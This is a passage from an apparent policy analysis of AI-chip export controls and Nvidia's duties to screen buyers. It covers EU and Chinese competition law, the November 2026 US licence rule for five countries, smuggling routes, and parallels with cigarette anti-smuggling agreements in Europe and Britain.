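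Dominant companies owe more to existing customers than to new ones. In *United Brands v Commission* (1978), the Court ruled that a banana company had abused its position by cutting off a Danish distributor after it took part in a rival's advertising campaign. A dominant supplier may not stop supplying a long-standing customer that follows normal commercial practice and places ordinary orders. A new customer usually has to meet a stricter test and show, among other things, that it cannot do business without the product. Nvidia removed firms it had already approved, which is riskier for a dominant company than turning away new ones.

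A dominant company's right to refuse an order also depends on the order's size. In *Sot. Lélos v GlaxoSmithKline* (2008), a drug company had stopped filling wholesalers' orders in Greece because they were exporting its medicines to countries with higher prices. The Court said that a dominant company may not refuse ordinary orders to prevent such exports, but may take reasonable steps against orders out of proportion to a customer's earlier business. Nvidia's position would be stronger than the drug company's, because EU law protects trade between member states but not smuggling to China. A sudden jump in orders would support a refusal under both US export rules and EU competition law.

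### The Chinese case against Nvidia

Chinese law can make it risky for Nvidia to obey American export rules. In April 2020 China's State Administration for Market Regulation approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of equipment that connects processors in data centres. Nvidia needed this approval because Mellanox had sales in China, and it came with several conditions. Nvidia had to keep supplying its processors and Mellanox's equipment to China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and could not force customers to buy the two together.

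The United States began to restrict Nvidia's most advanced chips two years later. In December 2024 the Chinese regulator opened an investigation, and in September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's anti-monopoly law and the terms of the Mellanox approval. It did not specify which terms and said it would continue to investigate. The announcement came during trade talks with the United States, so the regulator may have had reasons other than protecting competition.

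Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House members in December 2026 that some of the conditions were not public. After the regulator threatened to block the Mellanox deal, Nvidia agreed not to move key Mellanox technology to the United States. Teter said Chinese officials did not want the technology to become American technology that Chinese customers "couldn't continue to access", according to Broadband Breakfast. The officials seem to have foreseen that the United States might cut off the supply.

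Complying with one government could therefore mean breaking Nvidia's promises to the other. Under the terms BIS set in January 2026, sales of H200 chips to China must not delay orders from American customers. If the Mellanox conditions still apply, a Chinese buyer could call this discrimination. Beijing's complaint about supply is less credible for the H200, because Beijing itself blocked domestic sales of that chip, partly to protect China's chip industry, according to The Next Web.

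The approved-buyer list could also expose Nvidia to lawsuits in China. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue organisations that carry out foreign restrictions which discriminate against them. A Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia that lost its place on the list might bring such a claim. An American licence requirement would be a good defence in a California court, but a Chinese court might treat it as evidence against Nvidia.

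Nvidia has less to lose in China than it once did. Its forecast for the quarter to January 2027 assumes no revenue from data-centre processors there. But it still has employees, suppliers and other sales in the country, and China's anti-monopoly law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's annual sales for some merger violations. Nvidia can avoid adding to this risk, though not remove it, by asking every buyer the same questions about ownership, control and use instead of refusing buyers because they have Chinese names.

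### A refusal that Nvidia could defend

Much the same practices would help Nvidia in an American court, a European investigation and a dispute with an honest customer. Nvidia should decide alone, using written criteria related to export risk, and keep a record of the facts. Compliance staff should make the decision, because sales staff may know which customers also buy from AMD. Nvidia should tell the customer which facts are missing and when to expect an answer.

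Suppose a Malaysian cloud company that is 15% owned by a trust in Hong Kong normally buys 1,000 chips a year, then orders 5,000. Nvidia holds the order and asks who controls the trust, who the tenants are and how much power the site has. Within a month the company proves that a Malaysian family controls the trust and names tenants whom Nvidia can verify, but an engineer finds that the site can run only 1,500 chips.

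Nvidia could then ship 1,500 chips and release the rest when the new power supply is working and its inspectors have seen the first chips running. In a shortage, another customer would take the 3,500 chips Nvidia held back within weeks. If the company refused the visit, Nvidia would have good grounds to ship nothing and to tell BIS why.

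## The November 2026 licence rule and the threat of lost markets

Nvidia uses its approved-buyer list to screen individual customers. On 19 November 2026 the US government added a country-level control, requiring licences for advanced AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face harsher measures. Within about a week, Nvidia had reportedly told server assemblers to stop shipping to the four Southeast Asian countries.

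Such measures rest partly on the hope that companies and governments will fight smuggling to protect a valuable lawful trade. Some have good reason to, but others may respond to the threat of losing that trade by smuggling faster, changing routes or keeping quiet about what they know.

### What the rule requires

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's name for AI. BIS released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

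A company now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any of the five countries, or to pass them to another firm inside one of those countries. The requirement for domestic transfers matters because a smuggler can buy from a local reseller who never ships anything abroad. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

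Buyers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, expects this exemption to create a two-tier market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can keep filling their data centres in Singapore while local competitors wait for licences. The exemption also gives smugglers a reason to work through American companies, as they allegedly did with ALX Solutions in California and Janford Realtor in Florida.

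The rule also restricts how data centres anywhere in the world use the chips. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the limit at 12 million units of BIS's measure of chip performance, which is roughly 760 Nvidia H100s. Data centres that work together as one system count as one. Computing for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies is exempt.

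The rule closes a large lawful channel. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. So a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that nobody could lawfully sell to it. Data centres already renting more than the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

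To comply, exporters and data centres must both check their customers. An exporter must also check the data centre's tenants, and the data centre must find out who ultimately owns them. The duty continues after the sale. If a Malaysian operator buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, it needs a licence for the change of use, even if it took no part in the original export.

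BIS says it will monitor whether countries tolerate evasion. It may respond to those that do with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. It may also put the foreign firms involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Import restrictions could hurt industries that have nothing to do with AI. In its summary of the rule, BIS does not explain what a government would have to do, or fail to do, to count as tolerating evasion.

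### Nvidia's halt on shipments

Dell and Supermicro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not allow their orders to be shipped, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Reuters took the account from the Financial Times, whose three sources did not make clear whether the halt was temporary. Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro did not immediately comment. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said on 27 November that his government had not confirmed the halt.

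An assembler has usually bought the chips by the time a server is ready to ship, but if the report is right, Nvidia could still stop the server from leaving. A week after the report, Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia could not control how its chips move through the supply chain. Nvidia may be unable to control a server already in a Malaysian warehouse, but it was evidently able to stop two of the largest assemblers from sending more servers to Malaysia.

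Most of the shipments now needed a licence, which weakens the halt as evidence of Nvidia's power. Dell and Supermicro would have broken the law by sending them without one, so they had their own reasons to stop. A harder test would be whether assemblers would refuse a buyer they could still legally supply. Nvidia could have tried this with Megaspeed in June 2025, but it may never have told the assemblers about its ban.

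Stopping shipments to a whole country is also much easier than finding its careless distributors, because the destination is on the shipping papers, while judging a distributor takes visits, interviews and ownership searches. A halt lets Nvidia avoid unlicensed shipments while it works out its checks, but it cuts off university data centres as well as front companies.

### What the host governments said

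Singapore's ministries said they did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. They were also talking to American officials about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the US check how chips were being used. He said it was not Singapore's job to enforce other countries' export controls, but that the country expected businesses to comply with them.

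Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her country was prepared for the rule, did not want to be a route to China and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the likely effects. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Indonesian officials had already raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in the year, as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. They found unused server racks without processors, which suggests that the chips were never installed there.

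Three days before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether imported chips had been re-exported, and whether this was done lawfully. This is probably the most useful of the responses, because it could show how many chips are missing. It is also risky for Malaysia, because a large number of missing chips could become evidence that it had tolerated evasion.

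American officials have been encouraging so far. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation and said the United States wanted the country "to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". Congress may be less patient. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as a sign that America was serious about closing loopholes. Data-centre companies are still working out what the rule means. Serene Nah, Asia-Pacific head of the American operator Digital Realty, said it was "still an interim rule". BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

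### Who stands to lose

"Losing market access" means different things depending on who loses it, which people often don't specify. A designer loses the legal ability to sell in a country, a country loses the ability to buy, and an intermediary can lose its supplier even while its country remains open to everyone else.

| Threat | Who pays | What they can do about smuggling | Why the threat may fail |
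|---|---|---|---|
| A designer loses a market | The designer, and assemblers that sell there | Withhold chips, inspect sites and tell assemblers whom to refuse | In a shortage, it can sell the chips elsewhere |
| A country loses supply | Local cloud companies and their customers | The government can check customs records and prosecute | Honest firms pay for what others did |
| An intermediary loses its supplier | Its owners and staff | Check buyers and refuse doubtful orders | A front company has no future trade to lose |

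The November rule mainly threatens countries. It affects Nvidia indirectly, by requiring licences for many of its sales in the five countries. A careless distributor in Malaysia has to worry about its country's standing with the US government, but so does every competitor, including those that check their customers properly.

The American exemption also means that if BIS refused every licence, American cloud companies could still bring AI chips into Malaysia, but Malaysian-owned companies would lose their supply. Those companies have good reason to lobby their government for better enforcement, though they may equally lobby it to buy from China.

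### The case for deterrence

For the threat of a lost market to reduce smuggling, four things have to be true:

1. The lawful market is worth more to the threatened party than the diverted sales.
2. The threatened party can reduce smuggling.
3. It believes that the threat is real.
4. It expects good conduct to avert the penalty.

Lawful sales are almost certainly worth more to Nvidia than diverted ones. Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia shipments to Chinese firms, according to Ang. That is less than 7% of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter alone. A comparison with lawful sales in the same countries would be better, but Nvidia does not publish the figures needed. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Holds Server Orders in Four Southeast Asian Markets* (2026) reports that Nvidia recorded $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in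 2025, but this figure, like Nvidia's older billing figures, does not show the size of Singapore's own market.

Host countries are also likely to prefer the lawful trade, because a working data centre brings investment, jobs and cheaper computing for local firms, while a smuggled server may bring only a few weeks' warehouse rent. Whether resellers prefer it depends on whether they expect to stay in business.

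Nvidia can reduce smuggling by withholding chips. Governments can also help, but not always on their own. Malaysia lacks proper records of who buys AI chips there. According to Garekar, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complains that the US Justice Department and FBI did little to help with its investigations despite repeated requests, especially over Supermicro. If so, the US was asking Singapore to act against smugglers while giving it little help with the evidence.

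Until November, a government could reasonably have doubted that Washington would act, because it had abandoned its worldwide licensing scheme and taken a long time to blacklist Megaspeed. The new rule makes further licence requirements a credible threat, but import restrictions on Singapore are less credible because American companies run many data centres there and Washington wants the region to use American technology. Garekar sees a tension between the rule and that wider technology diplomacy.

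The weakest premise is that good conduct averts the penalty. Singapore was already investigating possible false declarations over servers, and Indonesia had raided Megaspeed's subsidiary, but both countries are on the list. BIS chose the five countries because they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". That risk depends on what smugglers do in a country, so a conscientious government may reduce it without bringing it down to normal. Good conduct is more likely to help individual companies, since they can apply for licences and Helberg promises that "trustworthy entities" will keep their access.

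BIS may also have weakened trust in the rules by what it now asserts about the legal status of earlier data centres that rented computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls some of these assertions "contestable". A company that followed BIS's published opinions of 2009 and 2014 could conclude that following today's rules will not protect it either.

### When checking buyers pays

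Take a designer that is deciding whether to check its buyers in a country more strictly. Let *p₀* be the chance of losing the market without the checks, *p₁* the chance with them, *V* the profit at stake and *C* the cost of checking. If the designer cares only about profit, the checks are worth making when:

(*p₀* − *p₁*) × *V* > *C*

The designer's incentive to run checks depends on how much they reduce the chance of a penalty. Even a very likely penalty gives the designer no reason to check if checking doesn't make the penalty less likely.

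In an example with invented figures, the designer sells $4 billion of chips a year in the country, with a gross profit of $3 billion. Checking costs $200 million a year. The designer also refuses $200 million of doubtful orders, which loses it another $150 million in profit when chips are plentiful, for a total cost of $350 million.

| Situation | Chance of losing the market without checks | Chance with checks | Expected loss avoided | Cost of checking | Does it pay? |
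|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good conduct counts for a lot | 30% | 10% | $600 million | $350 million | Yes |
| Good conduct counts for a little | 30% | 20% | $300 million | $350 million | No |
| The penalty comes regardless | 30% | 30% | Nothing | $350 million | No |
| Good conduct counts, but chips are scarce | 30% | 10% | $14 million | $204 million | No |

With plentiful chips, the checks have to cut the risk by about 12 percentage points to pay for themselves. If the government's decision does not depend on what the designer does, the benefit is zero however large the market is, so raising *V*, for example by threatening a longer ban, does not help.

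The last row uses the earlier estimate that refusing a $100 million order in a shortage costs about $1.8 million. If the designer could sell all the chips meant for the country elsewhere on the same terms, losing the whole $4 billion market would cost only about $72 million. A shortage therefore reduces the cost of losing a country's market as well as the cost of refusing a doubtful buyer. The threat would be stronger if the ban might outlast the shortage. If there were a 50% chance that the ban would last for one further year, when chips are plentiful, the expected profit at stake would rise to about $1.57 billion. The checks would then avoid an expected loss of $314 million, more than they cost this year.

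A host country is in the opposite position, because losing its supply does the most harm when chips are scarce and other sellers have none to offer. In late 2026, the threat to the five countries was probably stronger than the threat to Nvidia, even though Nvidia was better able to refuse suspicious orders. Nvidia had other reasons to be careful, including possible prosecution and new laws.

### How a penalty can provoke smuggling

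If a reseller thinks its market will close whatever it does, it may try to sell as much as possible first. Prosecutors allege that this happened in the Supermicro case, just before the worldwide licensing scheme was due to begin, a deadline companies had known about for months. Companies had three days' notice of the November rule, and its 30-day allowance covers only qualifying shipments already on their way. Short notice is hard on honest companies, but it leaves smugglers little time to stock up.

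Scarcity also raises the smugglers' profit on each chip. If a smuggler buys a chip for $30,000 and sells it for $45,000, the gain is $15,000 before expenses. If the resale price rises by a third, to $60,000, the gain doubles. A group smuggling 1,000 chips a month at the old price would make $15 million a month. If a crackdown cut that to 600 chips at the higher price, the group would make $18 million. China would get fewer chips, which is the purpose of the controls, but the smugglers could pay larger bribes.

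TechSpot's *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe*, which draws on a Financial Times report of December 2026, says that some high-end chips doubled in price in China within six months. The RTX 5090, a powerful graphics processor that US rules bar from China, rose from 20,000 to 50,000 yuan in five months. Most of that period came before the November rule, so other causes must have played a large part, probably including Nvidia's approved-buyer list and China's own import restrictions.

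The higher prices have helped draw the trade to Europe. According to the Financial Times' sources, smugglers buy chips in Britain, France, Germany and Denmark and send them through Hong Kong to mainland China. They started in late 2025, well before the rule, and have done more of it in recent months. "Everyone is trying to get more supplies through Europe," one person in the trade said. Hindustan Times' *Smugglers reroute Nvidia chips to China through Europe amid US crackdown* (2026) attributes this to lighter checks on sales to local customers than on sales to buyers in parts of Asia.

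This seems to have replaced only part of the lost supply, leaving China with fewer smuggled chips than before. The Southeast Asian routes could carry large servers for training AI models, while the European routes mostly carry individual chips, which buyers have to build into working systems in China. People who sell smuggled chips told the Financial Times that the new routes carried less and were less reliable. These sellers may benefit if customers think supplies are short, but the rise in prices is consistent with what they say.

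Sending these chips from Europe to China was already illegal without a licence. Adding Germany or Denmark to the list of countries would let BIS examine more of the purchases but burden thousands of ordinary buyers and anger allies. Nvidia could respond faster by asking European distributors the questions it now asks in Singapore, especially about orders for loose chips from firms with nowhere to install them. 14ymedio's *Los contrabandistas chinos desvían chips de IA a través de Europa* (2026) reports that Germany's customs directorate said it was following developments in cross-border trade, Danish authorities said they were watching compliance closely, and Britain and France declined to comment.

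Closing lawful channels can also lead their customers to buy from smugglers. Chinese companies that rented chips in Malaysia will have to find other computing power if BIS refuses the data centres' licences. They have had trouble buying chips lawfully at home. The US government approved sales of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but a House committee document indicates that most never shipped. The Chinese government restricted imports, and in late November Nvidia said it had stopped sending China its Hopper chips, which include the H200.

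Some of these customers will buy Chinese chips instead, as Beijing has urged. This reduces smuggling but also strengthens Huawei, so Washington may not count it as a success. Many Chinese companies still seem to prefer Nvidia's products when they can get them. A data-centre executive told the Financial Times that Chinese technology groups had ordered around two million RTX Pro 5500 chips, which US rules let Nvidia sell to China. Nvidia had reportedly told them it was unlikely to deliver.

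Governments have the same reason as assemblers to keep quiet about diversion they discover, and outsiders would find this silence the hardest effect to see. If Malaysia's customs checks reveal that thousands of chips are missing, Washington could treat the result as good enforcement or as proof of a bad record. Officials who expect the second response have a reason to check less carefully.

### Making good conduct worth it

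Penalties on firms should usually come before penalties on countries, because a firm controls its own sales and can do little about its competitors'. Suppose ten distributors in Malaysia each handle a tenth of the diverted chips and each have $50 million of future profit at stake. If all ten checked their buyers properly, the chance of Malaysia losing its supply would fall by 20 percentage points. If only one did, the chance would fall by about two points, which is worth $1 million to that distributor. If the checks cost $2 million, it won't make them. But if the threat is to cut off only that distributor, and checking lowers that risk by 20 points, the same checks are worth $10 million to it.

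However, a licence requirement for a whole country, like an approved-buyer list, covers a new front company from its first order. It is therefore a useful way to examine buyers, provided that BIS grants licences to honest ones reasonably quickly. Import restrictions serve a different purpose and would make sense only against a government that had clear evidence of smuggling and refused to act on it.

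Firms that report diversion also need to do better than firms that hide it. If the distributor with $50 million at stake has a one-in-four chance of being caught, hiding diversion costs it $12.5 million on average, so the penalty for a firm that reports should be less than a quarter of the full one. BIS already treats voluntary disclosure as a reason to reduce a fine, but a smaller fine gives a distributor little reason to report if it expects Nvidia to cut it off. Nvidia could promise to keep supplying a firm that reports early, names the buyer and hands over the serial numbers. The promise should not cover managers who took part in the scheme.

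BIS could offer governments something similar by defining tolerance of evasion as a failure to act on evidence. Malaysia could then publish the results of its customs checks without fearing that a large number of violations would automatically count against it. In return, it would have to share the records and pursue the companies responsible. Washington would also need to answer requests for evidence, or Singapore could fairly say it had no way to meet the standard.

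Countries and companies also need to know how to regain normal supply. BIS explains in its summary of the rule how the Commerce Secretary can add a country, but describes no test for removing one. A reasonable test might require American inspectors to find nearly all the chips in a random sample of data centres two years in a row. It might also require the country's records of server exports to China to match China's import records. Malaysia's records did not match China's in 2024 and 2025.

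Helberg's "standard for trusted AI data centres" could be the start of such a test. If Singapore helps write it, data centres that pass could get licences faster, and the country could come off the list once most of its chips were at sites that inspectors had checked. Nvidia could offer a similar test to buyers affected by its halt. Published requirements would help a Malaysian cloud company plan, which is hard to do while nobody has announced when the halt will end.

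## Cigarettes: manufacturers made to answer for smuggled goods

Under agreements with European governments that began in 2004, a cigarette manufacturer pays when customs officers seize its smuggled cigarettes, even without proof that it did anything wrong. No chip designer yet faces such a penalty. Britain has also made it a legal duty for manufacturers not to help smugglers, and a World Health Organization (WHO) treaty requires governments to make tobacco companies check their customers.

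The cigarette trade of the 1990s was a lot like today's trade in AI chips. A few large companies made most of Europe's cigarettes and sold them to distributors, some of whom supplied smugglers. Manufacturers profited from the first sale, wherever the cigarettes went next. Cigarette smugglers profited from differences in tax rather than from an export ban, but their margins could be even larger than those of chip smugglers. As late as 2016, cigarettes in some EU countries cost up to ten times as much as in neighbouring markets.

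*Assessment of the European Union's illicit trade agreements* (Joossens, Gilmore and colleagues, 2015) describes how the EU sued Philip Morris and two other companies in New York in November 2000, in effect accusing them of controlling smuggling operations. Ten member states joined the suit. A judge dismissed the smuggling claims because American courts need not collect another country's taxes, and an appeals court agreed in January 2004. Six months later, the governments and Philip Morris International settled without any admission of liability. The company accepted strict duties for twelve years, and the governments released it from civil claims over its past conduct.

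### Whom Philip Morris could supply

The European Commission's *Anti-Contraband and Anti-Counterfeit Agreement and General Release* (2004) contains the main duties. Its appendices set out how the company had to choose its customers. They are in *Exhibit 10.01*, a copy the company filed with American regulators.

Philip Morris had to investigate any distributor that wanted more than 25 million cigarettes a year for the EU or certain other countries. Someone from the company had to meet the applicant and visit its main premises. The applicant had to identify its directors, its affiliates and the bank accounts it would pay from, and provide a sales plan naming its own large customers as far as practicable. Philip Morris had to follow up at least once a year and whenever ownership changed.

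Philip Morris also had to verify that the distributor was able and willing to check its own wholesale customers. If Philip Morris was not satisfied, it had to refuse to do business with the distributor. No American rule comes this close to making a manufacturer cut off a distributor for careless checks. But Philip Morris decided for itself whether it was satisfied, which weakened the requirement. If OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, thought the company was breaking these rules, the Commission could ask an arbitrator to order the company to comply or to open its records.

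Philip Morris was also not allowed to sell more cigarettes into a market than smokers there would lawfully buy. If smokers in a country buy one billion Philip Morris cigarettes a year and distributors there order three billion, most of the order is going elsewhere, even if the paperwork is good.

Philip Morris had to stop supplying a customer, normally for five years, if a court convicted the customer of dealing in smuggled cigarettes or found in a civil case that it had done so. Without such a ruling, OLAF could present its evidence and ask the company to end supply. Philip Morris had 45 days to agree or explain its refusal, after which OLAF could go to the arbitrators. They could order a cut-off if the evidence showed that the customer had probably been smuggling, or if officials had seized more than 25 million cigarettes sold through the customer in a year and the customer had refused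 to help investigators.

If the offender bought from one of Philip Morris's distributors, Philip Morris had to ask that distributor to stop supplying it. If the distributor refused, Philip Morris had to cut off the distributor. Nvidia could have used a rule like this against whoever supplied Megaspeed after Nvidia banned it.

To trace smuggled goods, Philip Morris put a scannable label on most cases of 10,000 cigarettes and linked each label to the first buyer in a database that officials could search. Tracking usually stopped at that buyer. The agreement also required the company to consider compliance when paying and promoting sales staff. This would be a sensible rule for a server assembler whose sales staff can profit from a doubtful order.

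### One seizure through the payment formula

Suppose customs officers seize a container of 10 million Marlboro cigarettes. OLAF estimates that a container this size costs about €2 million in lost tax on average. OLAF sends Philip Morris a notice, and the company inspects the cigarettes. If they are genuine, the company must tell OLAF where and when it made them and who bought them first, and pay the tax that the country of seizure would have collected on a lawful sale.

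The payment rises fivefold once the year's seizures pass a baseline, originally 90 million cigarettes. The higher rate applies to the entire seizure that crosses the baseline and to every later seizure that year.

| What officers find | What Philip Morris pays |
|---|---|
| 10 million genuine cigarettes, with 40 million already seized that year | €2 million |
| 10 million genuine cigarettes, with 85 million already seized that year | €10 million |
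| 10 million counterfeits | Nothing |
| 10 million genuine cigarettes that the company can show were stolen | Nothing |
| 250 separate loads of 40,000 genuine cigarettes | Nothing, unless the loads count as a single seizure |

The last row reflects a minimum of 50,000 cigarettes per seizure. Officials can combine several loads if they show that the loads were part of the same scheme and close together in time and place.

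Customs officers miss most smuggled containers, so a manufacturer can profit from supplying smugglers even if it must pay for each container seized. The European Commission's *Technical Assessment of the Experiences with Applying the Anti-Contraband and Anti-Counterfeit Agreement* (2016) argues that a payment is usually several times the company's profit on the cigarettes, but this is true only of containers that are seized. Suppose the manufacturer earns €400,000 on a container and owes €2 million if it is seized. If officers intercept one container in ten, a rate the Commission considers optimistic, the expected payment is €200,000 and the manufacturer still gains €200,000. At the fivefold rate, the expected payment is €1 million and the sale loses money.

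Seizures never reached the baseline, so Philip Morris never paid the higher rate. In 2014 the parties raised the baseline to 450 million cigarettes, partly because seizures in more countries counted towards it. The new baseline was 24 times the number of genuine Philip Morris cigarettes that officers seized that year.

Most of what the company paid did not depend on smuggling. By February 2016 it had paid €68.2 million for seizures, while its fixed annual payments were due to give the governments about $1 billion over the life of the agreement.

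### Fewer smuggled Marlboros, but not less smuggling

The European Commission reports that member states seized 116 million genuine Philip Morris cigarettes in 2006 and 19 million in 2014, a fall of about 85%. Seizures of all cigarettes fell by only about a quarter between 2005 and 2014, so weaker policing can't explain most of the drop in Philip Morris seizures.

The agreement may not explain the whole decline either. According to its preamble, large-scale smuggling of the company's cigarettes had already fallen greatly before 2004. Smugglers also switched to smaller loads, which the agreement did not require officers to report. The Commission says nobody can prove what caused the decline, but considers it plausible that tighter control of supply pushed smugglers towards other products.

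A British case is better evidence that cutting off supply works. *Progress in combating cigarette smuggling* describes how manufacturers stopped exporting Regal and Superkings, two brands that smugglers had been bringing back into Britain. Customs seizures of both then fell sharply. The link between exports and seizures is easier to see because the change affected particular brands.

The supply of illicit cigarettes in the EU did not fall. Euromonitor, a market research company, estimated it at 64 billion in 2009 and 66 billion in 2014. Because lawful sales were shrinking, the illicit share of the market rose from 9.7% to 13.3%. "Cheap whites" replaced many of the smuggled Marlboros. Cheap whites are little-known brands, mostly made outside the EU, that typically have no lawful distribution there. In 2013, eight of the ten brands that officers seized most often were cheap whites.

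By then the EU had similar agreements with Japan Tobacco International, British American Tobacco (BAT) and Imperial Tobacco. Together with Philip Morris, these companies made more than 80% of the cigarettes sold lawfully in the EU. None of the agreements covered the makers of cheap whites. Agence Europe's *Commission confirms end of agreement with Philip Morris* reported that the Commission had decided not to negotiate a renewal of the Philip Morris agreement, which expired in July 2016.

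### Tiny payments and disputed counterfeits

Joossens and colleagues argue that the payments were far too small to deter anyone. By the end of 2012 the manufacturers had paid €70.7 million for seizures, none of it from BAT. That was about €8.3 million a year, or 0.08% of the €10 billion in tax that OLAF thought governments were losing every year to illicit cigarettes.

This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the €10 billion includes tax lost on counterfeits and cheap whites, which these companies did not make, and because a perfect deterrent would also bring in no payments. The paper's more damaging explanation for the low payments is that seizures tended to be too small to trigger them. In Poland, which seized the most cigarettes in the EU, the average seizure in 2011 was about 5,200 cigarettes, roughly a tenth of the minimum for a payment.

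The manufacturers also had a financial reason to call seized cigarettes counterfeit, and they were the first to classify them. They classified 78% of the cigarettes in reported seizures as counterfeit. Philip Morris put the figure for its own brands at 92% in 2011, although a study it had commissioned found that only 16% of the illicit Philip Morris cigarettes that Europeans smoked were counterfeit. The gap may exist because counterfeits travel in larger loads, but it is large enough to justify independent testing. Joossens and colleagues report that no independent laboratory had tested any of the seized cigarettes by October 2013.

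The manufacturers say that counterfeiters, not their own distributors, were behind most of the large seizures. The Commission largely agreed. It said that one large member state had checked 124 of the manufacturers' conclusions about whether seized cigarettes were genuine and found no errors, and that a company would risk serious legal trouble by lying to save a few thousand euros. It has since set up its own laboratory for these tests. Philip Morris had also invested in tracking, and told the authorities that it tracked cases of cigarettes almost everywhere in the world and expected to track individual packs for 80% of its sales by the end of 2017.

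The Commission admitted that it had spent too little on auditing Philip Morris. It had visited some factories but could not monitor distribution in more than 100 countries. So there is little independent evidence on whether the company refused careless distributors as the agreement required.

### The British duty

Unlike the EU, which had to negotiate its terms, Britain imposed a duty by law. Since October 2006, section 7A of the Tobacco Products Duty Act 1979 has required manufacturers, as far as is reasonably practicable, to avoid supplying cigarettes or rolling tobacco to people likely to smuggle them into the country. Manufacturers must also avoid supplies likely to reach smugglers through someone else.

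The word "likely" makes this British duty stricter than the American rule on chips, which lets a designer sell unless it is aware of a high probability that someone will break export law. The duty also applies to sales through an honest distributor whose customers smuggle the goods.

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, can warn a manufacturer that a brand or country carries a high risk of smuggling and require information about supply and demand there. When officers seize at least 100,000 cigarettes, the manufacturer must normally identify the factory, the date of manufacture and the first customer within a month. Texas Instruments, by contrast, could go two years without sending investigators any findings about its chips in Russian weapons.

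If HMRC thinks a manufacturer has broken the duty without a reasonable excuse, it sends a notice and waits six months. It then has 45 days to decide on a penalty of up to £5 million, taking into account seizures, lost tax and how well the manufacturer followed its own policy. *TOBCSC8250*, part of HMRC's internal manual, tells officials to score the manufacturer on whether it could reasonably have done more.

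HMRC has rarely used the power. In the first ten years only one penalty reached a tribunal, a £650,000 charge that HMRC imposed on BAT in 2014. *British-American Tobacco v Revenue and Customs* (First-tier Tribunal (Tax), 2017) concerned Cutters Choice, a brand of rolling tobacco that BAT sold to independent Belgian wholesalers, who sold it to shops. Belgian tax was much lower than British tax, so British smokers could save more than the cost of a coach trip by buying it in Belgium. They could lawfully bring some home for their own use, but smugglers bought it too.

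Both sides accepted that the wholesalers were not smugglers, but they disputed whether BAT had supplied Belgium in circumstances that made resale to smugglers likely. According to Monckton Chambers' *British-American Tobacco Ltd v HMRC First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber)* (2017), the tribunal held that HMRC did not have to prove that anyone had smuggled the tobacco. It still allowed BAT's appeal in part.

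The duty is still in force, and HMRC's *Excise Notice 477* (2025) explains how to comply. But the penalties are too small and slow to copy for chips. Nvidia takes in £5 million in less than half an hour, and Megaspeed brought in its $787 million worth of chips within five months of Nvidia's ban, before a British-style warning period would have ended.

### Article 7 of the WHO protocol

The WHO's Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products turned parts of the EU agreements into international law. It took effect in September 2018 and binds only the countries that have joined it. Under Article 7, they must require everyone in the tobacco supply chain, distributors included, to do three things:

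- check customers before and during a business relationship
- monitor whether sales match demand in the intended market
- report evidence that a customer is breaking the protocol's rules

The government may then designate the customer as blocked, but Article 7 does not require it to. This makes the protocol weaker than the Philip Morris agreement, under which a court finding led automatically to a cut-off. But the protocol is also broader, because a distributor has its own legal duty to check the next buyer, regardless of its contract with the manufacturer.

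Article 7 also covers cigarette-making machines, and their sellers must find out where the buyer will install them. An AI server is more like these machines than a cigarette, because it keeps producing something valuable for years.

Under Article 17 of the protocol, countries should consider charging companies for the tax lost on seized tobacco, but they don't have to charge them. Article 8 is firmer and bars governments from delegating their tracking duties to the tobacco industry. Chip regulators face the same choice about delegation when deciding whether to rely on Nvidia's software to locate its chips.

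### A payment for each missing chip

A similar payment for AI chips would remove the need to prove what a designer knew, which is the hardest part of a case against it. BIS would have to show only that a chip had gone missing or turned up where it should not be. The designer could then decide whether to drop a distributor, inspect it more often or accept the risk.

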